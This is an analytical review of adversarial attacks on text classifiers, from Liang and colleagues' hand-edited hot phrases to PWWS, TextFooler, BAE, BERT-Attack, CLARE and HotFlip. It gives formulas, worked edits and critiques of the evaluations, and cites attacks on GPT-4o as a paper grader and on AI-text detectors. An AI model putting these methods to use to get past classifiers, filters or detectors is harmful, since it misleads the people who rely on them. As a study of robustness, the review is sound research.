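To make a deletion, a person only has to decide which words the reader can do without. In the entry on *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, the gradients identify a single hot sample phrase, "seven-part British television series". Without the whole phrase, the first sentence would no longer tell the reader what *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* is, so Liang and colleagues allow only the removal of less important words, such as inessential adjectives or adverbs. They delete "British", which lowers the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5%, and keep "television", the more influential word, presumably because the reader needs it.

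A program could easily find the adjectives, but whether one is inessential depends on its role in the sentence. "British" adds little to an entry that also names Edward VIII and Thames Television, while "alleged" can't be removed from "alleged murderer".

The label was still Film after this deletion, which is typical according to Liang and colleagues. They treat deletion mainly as a way to reduce the number of insertions and replacements needed. But in one of the 26 texts they prepared for their evaluation, a single deletion was enough to change the label, and it left the network 94.2% confident in the wrong class.

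Their deletion for the word-level network is less careful. A text from the MPQA dataset lists five aims, beginning with "promotion of world security". They remove a phrase containing "promotion", apparently the whole first aim, and the label changes from Objective (87.8%) to Subjective (69.3%). The removed phrase is neither an adjective nor an adverb, and the reader loses one of the five aims.

### Combining the edits

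The classifier labels the entry on the Old Harbor Reservation Parkways, three roads in Boston, as Building with 83.7% confidence. Liang and colleagues delete a hot sample phrase, probably the "historic" in "three historic roads". They also insert a forged fact, "Some exhibitions of Navy aircrafts were held here," and replace an l in "Castle Island" with the digit 1. Separately, the deletion lowers the confidence by 27.3 percentage points, the insertion by 17.5 and the replacement by 10.1, but none of them changes the label. Together, they change it to Means of Transportation with 95.7% confidence.

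The joint effect is larger than the separate effects suggest. Adding up the three losses gives 54.9 points, which would leave Building with 28.8%, but it can't have more than the 4.3% that Means of Transportation leaves over. Percentages are a poor scale for adding, because the same shift in a network's internal score moves them less near 0% and 100%. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), correct for this:

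| Edit | Confidence in Building | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 1.64 | |
| Deletion only | 56.4% | 0.26 | −1.38 |
| Insertion only | 66.2% | 0.67 | −0.96 |
| Replacement only | 73.6% | 1.03 | −0.61 |
| Sum of the three changes | 21.1% | −1.32 | −2.95 |
| All three, as measured | at most 4.3% | at most −3.10 | at least −4.74 |

Even on this scale, the edits reinforce one another. The aircraft may count for more once "historic" no longer counts toward the other class, but this is a guess, because the network has nine layers. An attacker can combine weak edits into a strong attack, so each edit can stay small. But testing edits one at a time doesn't show which combination will work, and ten candidate edits allow 1,023 combinations.

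Liang and colleagues give no rule for choosing among possible edits, deciding which kind to try first, or knowing when to stop. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (2017) criticized their paper for not clearly stating the heuristics needed to find the right phrases and turn them into adversarial examples. The version of Liang and colleagues' paper published in 2018 adds examples and the link to watermarking, but still leaves most of the heuristics to the editor's judgment.

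### Whether the meaning survives

Liang and colleagues treat keeping the meaning and keeping the label as a single property, utility, but their own examples show that an edit can keep one without the other.

A topic label is very hard to invalidate. The first sentence of the Lionceau entry describes the Lionceau as a light aircraft, so one could add almost any sentence about the aircraft, true or false, without making it an entry about something else. The edited text is therefore valid, but it contains the made-up claim that the aircraft was in a film. Liang and colleagues answer that a forged fact does not hurt the text's "primary semantics", but in an encyclopedia it is vandalism, selected for being hard to refute. It also fails the condition that Vybornova and Macq set for presuppositions, because it creates a relation between the aircraft, a film and a director that was absent from the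 original. The clause about YG Entertainment does much better by the same standard because it is true and only describes something the entry already names.

Reviews are harder to edit without changing the correct label, because the label is itself a judgment about what the text means. The edits that work take more ingenuity than the forged facts. In a positive review of a Spider-Man film, Liang and colleagues add "boring" to a remark about the blockbusters that the reviewer "had to endure last boring summer", so the word describes the summer and not the film. Any reader would still call the review positive, but the network labels it negative with 90.2% confidence.

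A complaint about an iPod shows the same trick and its limits. The reviewer thinks the device suits "more casual listeners", and Liang and colleagues add that these listeners "might think the design is awesome and amazing". The praise comes from other people, and only as a possibility. Kim's network can't easily account for this because its filters cover at most five neighbouring words, too few to include both "might" and "awesome". The label flips from Negative, at 99.7%, to Positive, at 87.3%. A person would probably still read the review as a complaint, but a milder one than the customer wrote, and the added compliment would mislead anyone who wanted to know what customers think of the design.

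Changing "different from" to "not" also alters the meaning, but only slightly, since a composer who is different from the artist is not the artist. "Flim" and the missing "British" are about as harmless. The damage to meaning seems to grow with the amount of new content the attacker has to add, which depends on how far the target class is from the original.

### The 26 edited texts

For their evaluation, Liang and colleagues took one DBpedia entry at random from each of the 14 classes. They edited the Means of Transportation entry 13 times, aiming at a different wrong class each time, and edited each of the other 13 entries once. All 26 edited texts received the intended wrong label. Their table lists the edits in each text, and the two halves of it look rather different:

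| Average per edited text | One vehicle entry, 13 targets | 13 other entries, one target each | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot phrases inserted | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hot phrases replaced | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hot phrases deleted | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Confidence in the wrong label | 80.3% | 89.0% | 84.7% |

Forcing one text into every other class took more than twice as many edits per text as moving each of the other 13 entries to a single class, and it left the network less confident. Liang and colleagues say they chose the targets for those 13 entries arbitrarily. Several of those targets may have been easier to reach, and anyone who picks targets by hand can hardly avoid noticing which ones look promising.

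Insertion is the most common edit, appearing in 24 of the 26 texts, and it is the only edit in six of them. Ten texts needed all three kinds. One changed label through a replacement alone, and its figures match those of the "flim" example. The attack therefore relies most on the edit that demands the most writing. The averages understate the amount of writing because they count hot phrases rather than words. The sentence about the Cameron Crowe film, for example, has twelve words and contains four hot phrases.

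All 26 attempts succeeded, but they used only 14 original entries and half of the results come from one of them, so 100% isn't a success rate in the usual sense. That one is apparently the Lionceau entry, because the confidence and number of insertions for its Film version match the example in the first version of the paper. If the attack failed on 19% of entries, a random draw of 14 would still contain no failure about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes that Liang and colleagues reported every entry they tried. They don't say whether they abandoned any, how many drafts an entry took, or how long an editor could keep going. The editors had also invented the method, and nobody tested whether other people could do as well. For the word-level network, the paper gives four worked examples but no count.

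A comparison with the same editors working without the hot phrases is also missing. Most people could guess that "movie" and "directed by" make a text look like an entry on a film, and an attacker can test such guesses directly on the classifier. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that crowdworkers who craft word swaps with immediate feedback from a classifier can also fool it. Without the missing comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the gradients and how much to the person using them.

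### What the students noticed

To test how readers respond to the edits, Liang and colleagues gave 20 texts each to 23 students at their university who knew nothing about the project. Ten of each student's texts contained edits, but the students didn't know which. They labelled every text and marked any edits they suspected.

The students classified 94.2% of the original texts correctly and 94.8% of the edited ones, a difference of one or two answers out of 230. The edits therefore made no visible difference to the topic label. This is good evidence of validity for encyclopedia entries, though the edits were unlikely to change their topics anyway. The students saw no reviews, so the study didn't test whether people still read the edited iPod complaint as a complaint. They also didn't compare the original and edited texts side by side or answer questions about the content, so the study can't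 show that the meaning stayed the same.

The result on naturalness is more striking because the students found so few of the changes. Across all their readings, the edited texts contained 594 changes. The students marked 240 places, of which 12 were real changes, or 5.0% of the marks and 2.0% of the changes. They marked about ten places each, so they weren't inattentive. Their hit rate is not very far from guessing. Random marking would find about four changes if each were a single word, and more where the change was a whole sentence, given 2.6 changes in an edited text of about 75 words and half of the marks falling on unedited texts.

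The original texts probably explain part of this. DBpedia entries often break off mid-sentence, with the title added at the end. The *Maisie* entry, for example, ends with "In Mary C. Maisie (film)". Readers looking for tampering will find many oddities in the original text, which makes a small edit harder to notice. The students were also at a university in Beijing, and most presumably read English as a second language, which may have made it harder for them to spot "aircrafts" or an odd adjective. Testing the attacks on carefully edited news articles with native speakers would be harder.

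The study also doesn't separate the kinds of edit, so we can't tell whether the 12 discoveries were typos or forged facts. The difference matters because typos need almost no human work and forged facts need a lot. If readers mostly overlooked the typos too, the case for a human editor would be weaker than the examples suggest.

### How much work is too much

Liang and colleagues reported 10 to 20 minutes of editing per text in the first version of their paper, and about 15 minutes in the published one. The 26 texts therefore took six or seven hours to edit, on top of the time spent searching the training set. Liang and colleagues don't break down the 15 minutes, but much of it must have gone to looking up facts, inventing others and checking that no search refutes the invented ones.

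They consider this acceptable "for common attack scenarios" and add that attackers would willingly spend longer on a good text. That is plausible for an attacker who needs to get one phishing page past a filter, but much less so for one who sends thousands of different messages. They seem to recognize this difference, because they name automatic editing as future work, both for large-scale attacks and for producing enough adversarial examples to retrain a classifier.

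Ren and colleagues object that the method involves "considerable human participation", particularly in the online search for facts to insert. Neither side disputes the amount of work. Ren and colleagues wanted an attack they could run on standard datasets and compare with others. They generated 2,000 adversarial examples with each method they tested, and editing that many by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 500 hours. An attack that relies on an editor's ingenuity is also hard to compare with other attacks, since another editor would have written different sentences.

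*Challenge AI Mind* (2018) draws the opposite conclusion about people and proposes more human work, through a crowdsourcing system in which some people write the adversarial texts and others validate them. It lists the three edits of Liang and colleagues among several earlier attacks and says that such changes harm the integrity of the text and leave it unnatural and meaningless. This description is plainly unfair to the *Hot Issue* entry, and the students' marks don't support it either, though it fits some of the character-level attacks on the same list.

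Ren and colleagues report that later attacks mainly substitute words. Like them, most researchers chose substitution to avoid fabricated content and to run attacks without an editor. They gave up insertion, which Liang and colleagues had used in all but two of their 26 texts.

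## Replacing the editor with rules and synonym lists

An attack without an editor needs a mechanical way to decide which edits keep the meaning of a text. Most researchers restrict the program to edits that a dictionary or a rule of grammar permits. The program can then test many of these on the classifier and keep the ones that fool it. The restriction leaves far fewer possible edits, and a synonym from a dictionary may not fit the sentence around it.

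### Rules for all three edits

Samanta and Mehta published their attack in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* in July 2017, a few months after the first version of Liang and colleagues' paper. They kept insertion, replacement and deletion, but wrote rules for choosing among them.

The program first scores how much each word contributes to the label. For a word w in a text s with the label y, the contribution is

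C(w, y) = p(y | s) − p(y | s without w), if the label stays the same

C(w, y) = p(y | s) + p(y′ | s without w), if the label changes to y′

The first line is ordinary occlusion. The second ranks words whose deletion changes the label ahead of all others. Suppose a review is classified as positive with a probability of 0.60. A word whose deletion lowers this to 0.51 scores 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09. If deleting a word lowers it to 0.49, the label changes to negative, which now has a probability of 0.51, and the word scores 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11.

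To save time on long reviews, Samanta and Mehta approximate the contribution with the negative gradient of the loss:

C(w, y) ≈ −∇_w J(F, s, y)

The minus sign is there because their classifier encodes text as a count of how often each word occurs. Deleting one occurrence changes the count by −1, so the estimated change in the loss is −1 times the gradient. This score keeps the sign of the gradient, which Liang and colleagues discard. A word that counts against the correct label therefore gets a negative score, and the program leaves it until last.

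For each word, the program then builds a pool of candidates from three sources. The first is synonyms, such as "nice" and "decent" for "good". The second is typos that happen to be real words, such as "god" and "goods", because a spell checker would catch any others. The third is *genre keywords*, which are words that suggest one verdict in film reviews generally but the opposite in reviews of a particular genre. Samanta and Mehta's example is "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but criticism of a horror film. If the classifier ignores genre, adding "hilarious" to a negative review of a horror film should push the classifier towards a positive label, while readers still take the word as a complaint.

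The program finds genre keywords from word counts, treating a word as distinctive of a class if it is frequent in that class and rare in the other. To attack a negative horror review, it looks for words that are distinctive of positive reviews overall but of negative reviews within horror. These words serve the same purpose as hot training phrases, but finding them requires no gradients.

The program goes through the words of the text in order of contribution and applies these rules until the label changes:

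1. If the word is an adverb with a high contribution, delete it.
2. Otherwise, pick the candidate with the lowest contribution to the current label. If the word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate in front of it.
3. In all other cases, replace the word with the candidate. A genre keyword must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, or the program moves on to the next-best candidate.

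The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) condenses Samanta and Mehta's whole procedure into a short if/else statement, and no step requires a person. But Samanta and Mehta, who criticised Liang and colleagues for vague heuristics, don't say how high a contribution must be to count as "considerably high".

The first rule, which removes adverbs, replaces the editor's judgment about which words readers don't need. Deleting an adverb usually leaves a grammatical sentence, but removing one such as "never" or "hardly" can reverse the meaning.

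### The automatic version of Liang and colleagues' attack

Samanta and Mehta tested their program on IMDB film reviews, which the classifier labels positive or negative, and on Twitter posts, for which it predicts the writer's gender. They compared the program with their own automatic version of Liang and colleagues' method, which they call TextFool.

| Texts and attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Texts with a changed label |
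|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFool | 74.53% | 74.13% | 0.64% |
| IMDB, Samanta and Mehta without genre keywords | 74.53% | 57.31% | 42.76% |
| IMDB, Samanta and Mehta with genre keywords | 74.53% | 32.55% | 90.64% |
| Twitter, TextFool | 63.43% | 63.23% | 0.03% |
| Twitter, Samanta and Mehta | 63.43% | 50.10% | 58.53% |

The attack changed 90.64% of labels but left accuracy at 32.55%, probably because the program starts from whatever label the classifier gives, even a wrong one. With two classes, changing a wrong label makes it right. The classifier mislabelled a quarter of the reviews before the attack, so if the attack changed 90.64% of both right and wrong labels, accuracy would be about 30%, close to the reported figure. The share of changed labels is therefore the better measure of the attack. The classifier's initial error rate also made it a weak target.

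The genre keywords more than double the number of changed labels, which supports Liang and colleagues' idea of taking words from the target class. However, Samanta and Mehta do not report testing whether readers still give these reviews their original label.

Liang and colleagues changed the label of all 26 texts they edited by hand, while TextFool changed the label of fewer than one IMDB review in 150. This difference could mean that Liang and colleagues' success came almost entirely from the human editing, and that the hot phrases are almost useless without it.

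The lack of a human editor can't explain most of TextFool's failure. Samanta and Mehta's program has no editor either, and even without genre keywords it changes 67 times as many IMDB labels as TextFool does.

Samanta and Mehta say they implemented TextFool "to the best of our abilities" and that their version may be inexact. In the examples they print, it mostly makes typos ("winer", "tael", "intersting") and swaps or adds single words. None of these examples adds a fact, although Liang and colleagues used insertion in 24 of their 26 texts. Typos also work differently on this classifier. The right misspelling can push a character-level network towards a chosen class, but a classifier that counts words probably treats "winer" as an unknown word, which amounts to deleting "winner".

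The Twitter figure is also doubtful, because 0.03% of the 2,004 test texts is less than one text, yet accuracy fell by 0.2 points, or about four texts. The comparison does show that two researchers could not turn the published description into a working program. The description left out details that a program could have used, as well as the editor's skill.

### "Winner" becomes "whiner"

One positive review in Samanta and Mehta's paper calls a vampire film "a real winner". Their program changes "winner" to "whiner", which passes a spell check. It also changes "vicious blood suckers" to "horrible blood suckers" and deletes "interesting" from "an interesting 2 hours", leaving "an 2 hours". The classifier then labels the review negative. A reader would probably still call it positive, because it ends by recommending the film to vampire lovers, but would be confused by "whiner".

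Samanta and Mehta used a similarity score from spaCy, a text-processing library, to check whether the edited IMDB reviews kept their meaning. On average, the original and edited reviews scored 0.92 with genre keywords and 0.97 without them, where 1 means identical. They take these scores as evidence that the meaning survives.

The score can't show this, because spaCy normally compares the average word vectors of the two texts. The vampire review has 63 words. Even if the vectors of different words had nothing in common, replacing three words with unrelated ones would give a score of 60/63, or 0.95, and replacing five would give 0.92. Real word vectors have a lot in common, so real scores would be higher. The score mainly measures how few words the program changed, even though one changed word can ruin a sentence.

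### Probability weighted word saliency

In 2019, Ren and colleagues dropped insertion and deletion and kept only replacement. Their method, *probability weighted word saliency* (PWWS), takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words grouped by meaning. Names, places and numbers seldom have synonyms, so PWWS can also replace them with others of the same type that are frequent in texts of another class. PWWS is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's confidence scores.

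For each word wᵢ in a text x with the correct label y, the program tries every permitted substitute and keeps the one that lowers the probability of y most. The size of that drop is

ΔPᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with the best substitute for wᵢ)

The program also measures the word's *saliency*, S(wᵢ), by occlusion with a symbol for an unknown word. It then combines the two into a score:

Hᵢ = φ(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ, where φ(S)ᵢ = e^S(wᵢ) / Σₖ e^S(wₖ)

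The softmax function φ turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. The program then makes the chosen replacements in order of H until the label changes.

Ranking words by saliency alone can lead an attacker to a poor choice, because an influential word may have no useful synonym. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.40, but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.05. Another has a saliency of 0.10 and a synonym that lowers the probability by 0.30. Occlusion would rank the first word higher. In PWWS, the first word's saliency weight is only e^0.3, or about 1.35, times the second's, so the second word scores more than four times as high and is replaced first.

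Saliency can have only a little influence in this formula. Each saliency in a text is the same starting value minus a probability, so any two differ by at most 1, and no word can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. The order therefore depends mostly on the measured effect of each substitute.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with four simpler methods that use the same substitutes. These are the results on IMDB reviews for a word-level network of Kim's type, which labelled 86.55% of the reviews correctly before the attacks:

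| Method | Accuracy after the attack | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 45.36% | 22.01% |
| Synonyms chosen by gradient | 37.43% | 20.53% |
| Best tested synonyms, in reading order | 10.00% | 15.06% |
| Best tested synonyms, in order of saliency | 9.64% | 14.38% |
| PWWS | 5.50% | 3.81% |

Most of the fall in accuracy comes from testing each synonym on the classifier, even if the program replaces words in the order they appear. Sorting the words by saliency lowers accuracy only slightly further. The main benefit of PWWS is that it needs far fewer edits. For an average review of 326 words, the replacement rates correspond to roughly 12 changed words with PWWS and 67 with the gradient method.

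Yoo and colleagues later found a smaller advantage. When they attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, they succeeded 58.2% of the time using the PWWS order, 53.7% using the gradient order and 53.9% using random order. A plain greedy search, which looks for the best replacement anywhere in the text before every edit, succeeded 63.2% of the time but needed 1,480 queries per text, compared with 395 for PWWS.

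### Why the gradient picks poor synonyms

The gradient does much worse in Ren and colleagues' test than in Yoo and colleagues' because Ren and colleagues used it to choose the synonym as well as the word to replace. They multiplied the gradient by the difference between the two words' vectors, a linear estimate that is unreliable when the vectors are far apart, as those of WordNet synonyms can be in the classifier's embedding space. Yoo and colleagues used the gradient only to decide which word to replace first, and chose the synonym by testing the candidates on the classifier.

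The "dull plot" classifier shows how this goes wrong. Its score for a text is twice the highest first number in the word vectors minus the highest second number. The vector for "dull" is (0.9, 0.2), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector is (−0.428, 0). Suppose "dull" has two synonyms with the invented vectors below.

| Substitute for "dull" | Vector | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | P(negative) afterwards |
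|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.34 | +0.40 | 0.525 |
| flat | (0.6, 1.3) | +0.13 | +0.50 | 0.475 |

The estimate ranks "slow" higher, which leaves the label negative, although "flat" would have changed it. The estimate is wrong because "plot" supplies the highest second number, 0.5, so a small change to the second number of "dull" has no effect and its gradient is zero. Substituting "flat" raises that number to 1.3, above the 0.5 from "plot", and changes the score a lot. Running the classifier on both versions would have found the better synonym with two queries.

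The problem should be worse for a character-level network, where a synonym changes most of a word's letters at once and, if its length differs, shifts all the letters after it. Ren and colleagues' gradient method was a weaker attack than random synonyms on such a network trained on news articles. It reduced accuracy to 72.14%, while random synonyms reduced it to 67.80%.

### What a synonym list lets through

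In one IMDB review, PWWS replaces "funny" with "laughable", and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative. WordNet can supply this synonym because both words can describe something that makes people laugh. But "laughable" usually expresses contempt, so there is some reason for the label to change.

The rule for numbers does more damage. A reviewer writes "i gave this movie 1/10!", and PWWS changes the rating to 7, a frequent number in positive reviews. The classifier then labels the review positive with 89.77% confidence. Readers might still call it negative because of its other complaints, but an editor would have rejected the change because it alters the clearest statement of the reviewer's opinion.

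Other substitutes match a different sense of the original word. In a list of topics attached to a question on Yahoo! Answers, *My Little Pony* becomes "My Little Jigger" (both words can mean a small measure of spirits), and a car boot sale becomes a "Railroad rush sale". A synonym list has an entry for each sense of "pony", but the program cannot determine which sense a text uses.

Ren and colleagues tested the results on six workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For the IMDB word-level network, the workers read 100 original and 100 edited reviews, mixed together. They labelled each review and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified it. They labelled 98% of the originals and 93% of the edited reviews correctly, and their average suspicion rating was 1.80 for the originals and 2.50 for the edited reviews.

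Ren and colleagues conclude that readers can hardly perceive the changes. The labels mostly support this conclusion, but the suspicion scores are less reassuring. An increase of 0.70 is sizeable on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. The average doesn't show whether every edited review looked slightly odd or a minority looked obviously tampered with. The increase was smaller for news articles, from 2.62 to 2.89, partly because the workers were already more suspicious of the originals.

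Restricting an attack to synonyms weakens it most when the classifier sorts texts by topic. PWWS reduced the accuracy of word-level networks to 56.72% on news articles and 57.71% on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 5.50% on IMDB. This is unsurprising, because a synonym for a sports term is usually another sports term. Topic classifiers were easy for Liang and colleagues to fool, because their editors could add a sentence about a film to an entry on an aircraft.

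### Candidates from embeddings and language models

Four later attacks replaced WordNet with larger sources of candidates. All four measure a word's influence by occlusion or by testing edits directly, so they need the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Checks | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (2019) | Nearest words in an embedding space built for synonyms | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Replacement |
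| BAE (2020) | BERT's predictions for a hidden word | Sentence similarity, part of speech for replacements | Replacement, insertion |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's predictions with the word visible | Sentence similarity, antonym list for reviews | Replacement |
| CLARE (2020) | RoBERTa's predictions for a hidden word | Sentence similarity, minimum probability | Replacement, insertion, merging |

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler. It ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn, then looks up to 50 neighbours of each important word in an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. It drops neighbours with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. If several of the remaining words change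 the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

TextFooler reduced a word-level network's accuracy on news topics from 91.5% to 1.5%, far below what PWWS achieved, and BERT's from 94.2% to 12.5%. But it changed 22% of the words to fool BERT, and the neighbouring words it substitutes are often poor synonyms. For example, it changed a company's plan "to deliver live television" into "to doing viva television". Jin and colleagues nevertheless dismiss Liang and colleagues' phrase insertions and deletions as unnatural, though the students in Liang's study had spotted only 2% of the changes.

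The other three attacks use *masked language models*, which learn from large amounts of text to fill in missing words. BERT and RoBERTa are examples. Their suggestions usually suit the sentence, which solves the "viva television" problem, but they can change its meaning. For example, if "good" is missing from "the food was good", "bad" fits just as well.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hide an important word, or insert a blank beside it, and use BERT to suggest 50 words for the gap. They use the Universal Sentence Encoder to reject suggestions that change the meaning. Against BERT classifiers, insertion alone reduced accuracy more than replacement alone on all seven datasets they tried. On MR film reviews, replacement alone reduced accuracy from 85% to 44%, insertion alone to 32%, and a free choice of either at each position to 20%.

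The inserted words don't have to come from the target class. When "This film offers many delights and surprises" becomes "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", BERT labels it negative, even though two of the three added words, "lovely" and "pleasant", are positive.

The similarity check is no more reliable than spaCy's score was for Samanta and Mehta. When BAE both replaced and inserted words at the same position, the encoder scored the results as more similar to the original than texts with replacements alone. But Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators found the texts with both edits less natural and mislabelled them slightly more often. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that researchers need human judges.

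In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) leave the original word in place when they use BERT to generate alternatives. They point out that if "cat" is missing from "I like the cat", "dog" is as likely as anything else, whereas leaving "cat" visible keeps the suggestions closer to that word. For reviews, they also use a dictionary to remove known antonyms. They admit that some suggestions are still antonyms or irrelevant words.

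BERT-Attack took about 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which uses a genetic algorithm to produce successively better versions of a text. Liang and colleagues' human editors took about 15 minutes per text, so automation isn't always faster, although the editors worked on shorter texts.

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, the only one of the four attacks that restores both insertion and deletion. At each position, CLARE tries replacing the word, inserting a new word after it, and *merging* it with the next word, which means hiding both and filling the gap with one word. Merging works as a deletion when the new word is one of the original two, as when "New York" becomes "York". To protect the grammar, CLARE merges only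 words within noun phrases. It keeps the most damaging action at each position, then applies these actions from most to least damaging until the label changes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the three edits separately against BERT on news articles:

| Permitted edits | Attack success rate | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Merging only | 47.2% | 6.2% |
| Replacement only | 66.7% | 7.7% |
| Insertion only | 68.1% | 7.2% |
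| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% |

The replacement rate here includes inserted and merged words. As in the hand-edited texts, insertion is the strongest edit and deletion the weakest, and combining edits works better than using any one alone. When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the rule that a new word must be probable in its context according to a language model, the success rate rose to 95.7%, but the text became much less fluent.

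Even a fluent insertion of one word can change the correct answer. One example comes from a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In the first sentence, a woman tries a spell and "nothing happened". In the second, she becomes frustrated when the spell doesn't work. The correct label is "neutral". CLARE inserts "unexpected" to make "nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier changes its answer to "contradiction". That answer is reasonable because the new text suggests that the spell worked.

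BAE and CLARE also insert only single words at each position. They therefore automate the kind of insertion that needed the least human work, not the kind that required looking up a fact about a record label or inventing a film role for an aircraft.

Comparing the success rates of these attacks is risky. In Jin and colleagues' own test, TextFooler changed about 87% of BERT's correct labels on news articles, but in the CLARE paper its success rate on the same dataset is 56.1%. The difference may come from different similarity thresholds, texts or versions of the classifier. Yoo and colleagues point out that researchers often introduce a new search method together with new rules about permitted edits. If the success rate rises, nobody can tell whether the search improved or the rules became looser.

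### Tests on newer models

Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests, often on old classifiers. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses PWWS against convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer design for long sequences. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses TextFooler and BERT-Attack on models with 110 to 250 million parameters, small by current standards. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on one dataset from 78% to 26%. Researchers choose these attacks partly for convenience. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) notes that TextAttack, a popular software package for such tests, offers little support for methods newer than 2021.

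*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) attacked language models that grade scientific papers. TextFooler had a success rate of up to 95% against GPT-4o, while Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1 were somewhat more resistant. These models give scores instead of choosing between fixed categories, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for topic or review classifiers.

Synonym swaps also remain a problem for programs that detect AI-written text. In the competition described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), they were among the three hardest edits to handle, with a score of 61.3%, even though the teams had the code that made the swaps. The two winning teams still detected 97.7% of the machine-written texts across all types of edit. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) reports a milder effect on a detector built on ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT. After training on edited texts, the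 detector scored 0.962 under synonym replacement, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. None of these tests covers a model released since mid-2025, so they don't show how well the leading models of 2026 would resist the same attacks.

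## Searching the whole vocabulary by gradient

PWWS, TextFooler and similar attacks make a short list of substitutes for each word and run the classifier on them. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, can work without such a list because it uses the gradient to choose both the new symbol and its position, by estimating the effect of every possible swap. Later attacks use gradients to find phrases that work on any text, or to adjust probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary. Searching the whole vocabulary gives the attacker far more options than a synonym list does, but most of them change the meaning or produce nonsense.

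### One backward pass for every swap

In a one-hot encoding, replacing character a with character b at position i lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. The linear estimate therefore reduces to a subtraction:

change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

Liang and colleagues checked "flim" with the same calculation, but they took the misspelling from a published collection, while HotFlip finds its own. On the character-level network they attacked, one forward and one backward pass would give the gradient for all 70 characters at all 1,014 positions. Subtracting pairs of these numbers estimates the effects of about 70,000 swaps. Measuring those effects exactly would require running the classifier once for each swap.

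For a word-level network, the estimate becomes (e_b − e_a) · ∇J, where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two words and ∇J is the gradient at that position. Kim counted a vocabulary of 18,765 words in the MR film reviews, so one backward pass scores about 375,000 swaps in a 20-word review. But the same estimate led to the wrong synonym in the "dull plot" example.

### Insertions, deletions and combinations

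HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as chains of character swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues give every word a fixed number of character slots, with blanks at the end. Deleting the first letter of "ships" shifts the rest left, which takes five swaps: s to h, h to i, i to p, p to s, and s to a blank. Turning "past" into "pas!t" takes only two, because the t becomes an exclamation mark and the blank after it becomes a t. The program adds up the estimates for all the swaps.

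A long chain of swaps could score highly just because its sum has more terms, so HotFlip divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps. This is the length of the vector that describes the edit, since each swap adds one −1 and one +1. HotFlip divides the sum for "hips" by 3.2 and the sum for "pas!t" by 2. In a network that reads the text as one unbroken row of characters, a deletion would shift every character after it, and the estimate would presumably be much worse.

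To combine edits, HotFlip uses *beam search*, which keeps several of the most promising partly edited texts instead of only the best one. At each step the program recomputes the gradient for each of these texts and adds the estimate for the next edit to the running score. For three edits c₁, c₂ and c₃ the score is

∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

where x₀ is the original text, x₁ the text after the first edit and x₂ the text after two. Each new gradient takes the earlier edits into account, which matters because edits can reinforce one another, as in the entry on the Old Harbor parkways. For a 200-character text, a 70-character alphabet, a beam of ten texts and five edits, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Testing every swap exactly would take about 700,000 forward passes.

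Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a character-level classifier trained on AG News, a set of news articles in four classes. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters. With beam search, it produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than nine articles in ten. When a wrong label at any confidence counted as a success, it changed only 4.2% of the characters on average. About 80% of its edits were swaps, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" alone changed the label from World to Science/Technology.

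HotFlip accepts a character edit only if the result is not a word in the vocabulary. Samanta and Mehta instead accepted only typos that are real words, to get past spell checkers. A reader can easily repair "mooP" but has no reason to suspect that "moon" was once "mood". HotFlip's rule therefore protects the meaning, but it makes every edit easy for a spell checker to find.

### Forty-one film reviews

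This protection isn't available for whole words, since a reader can't repair a "good" that has become "bad". For their word-level test, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network of Kim's design, trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and added three conditions:

1. The embeddings of the old and new words must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
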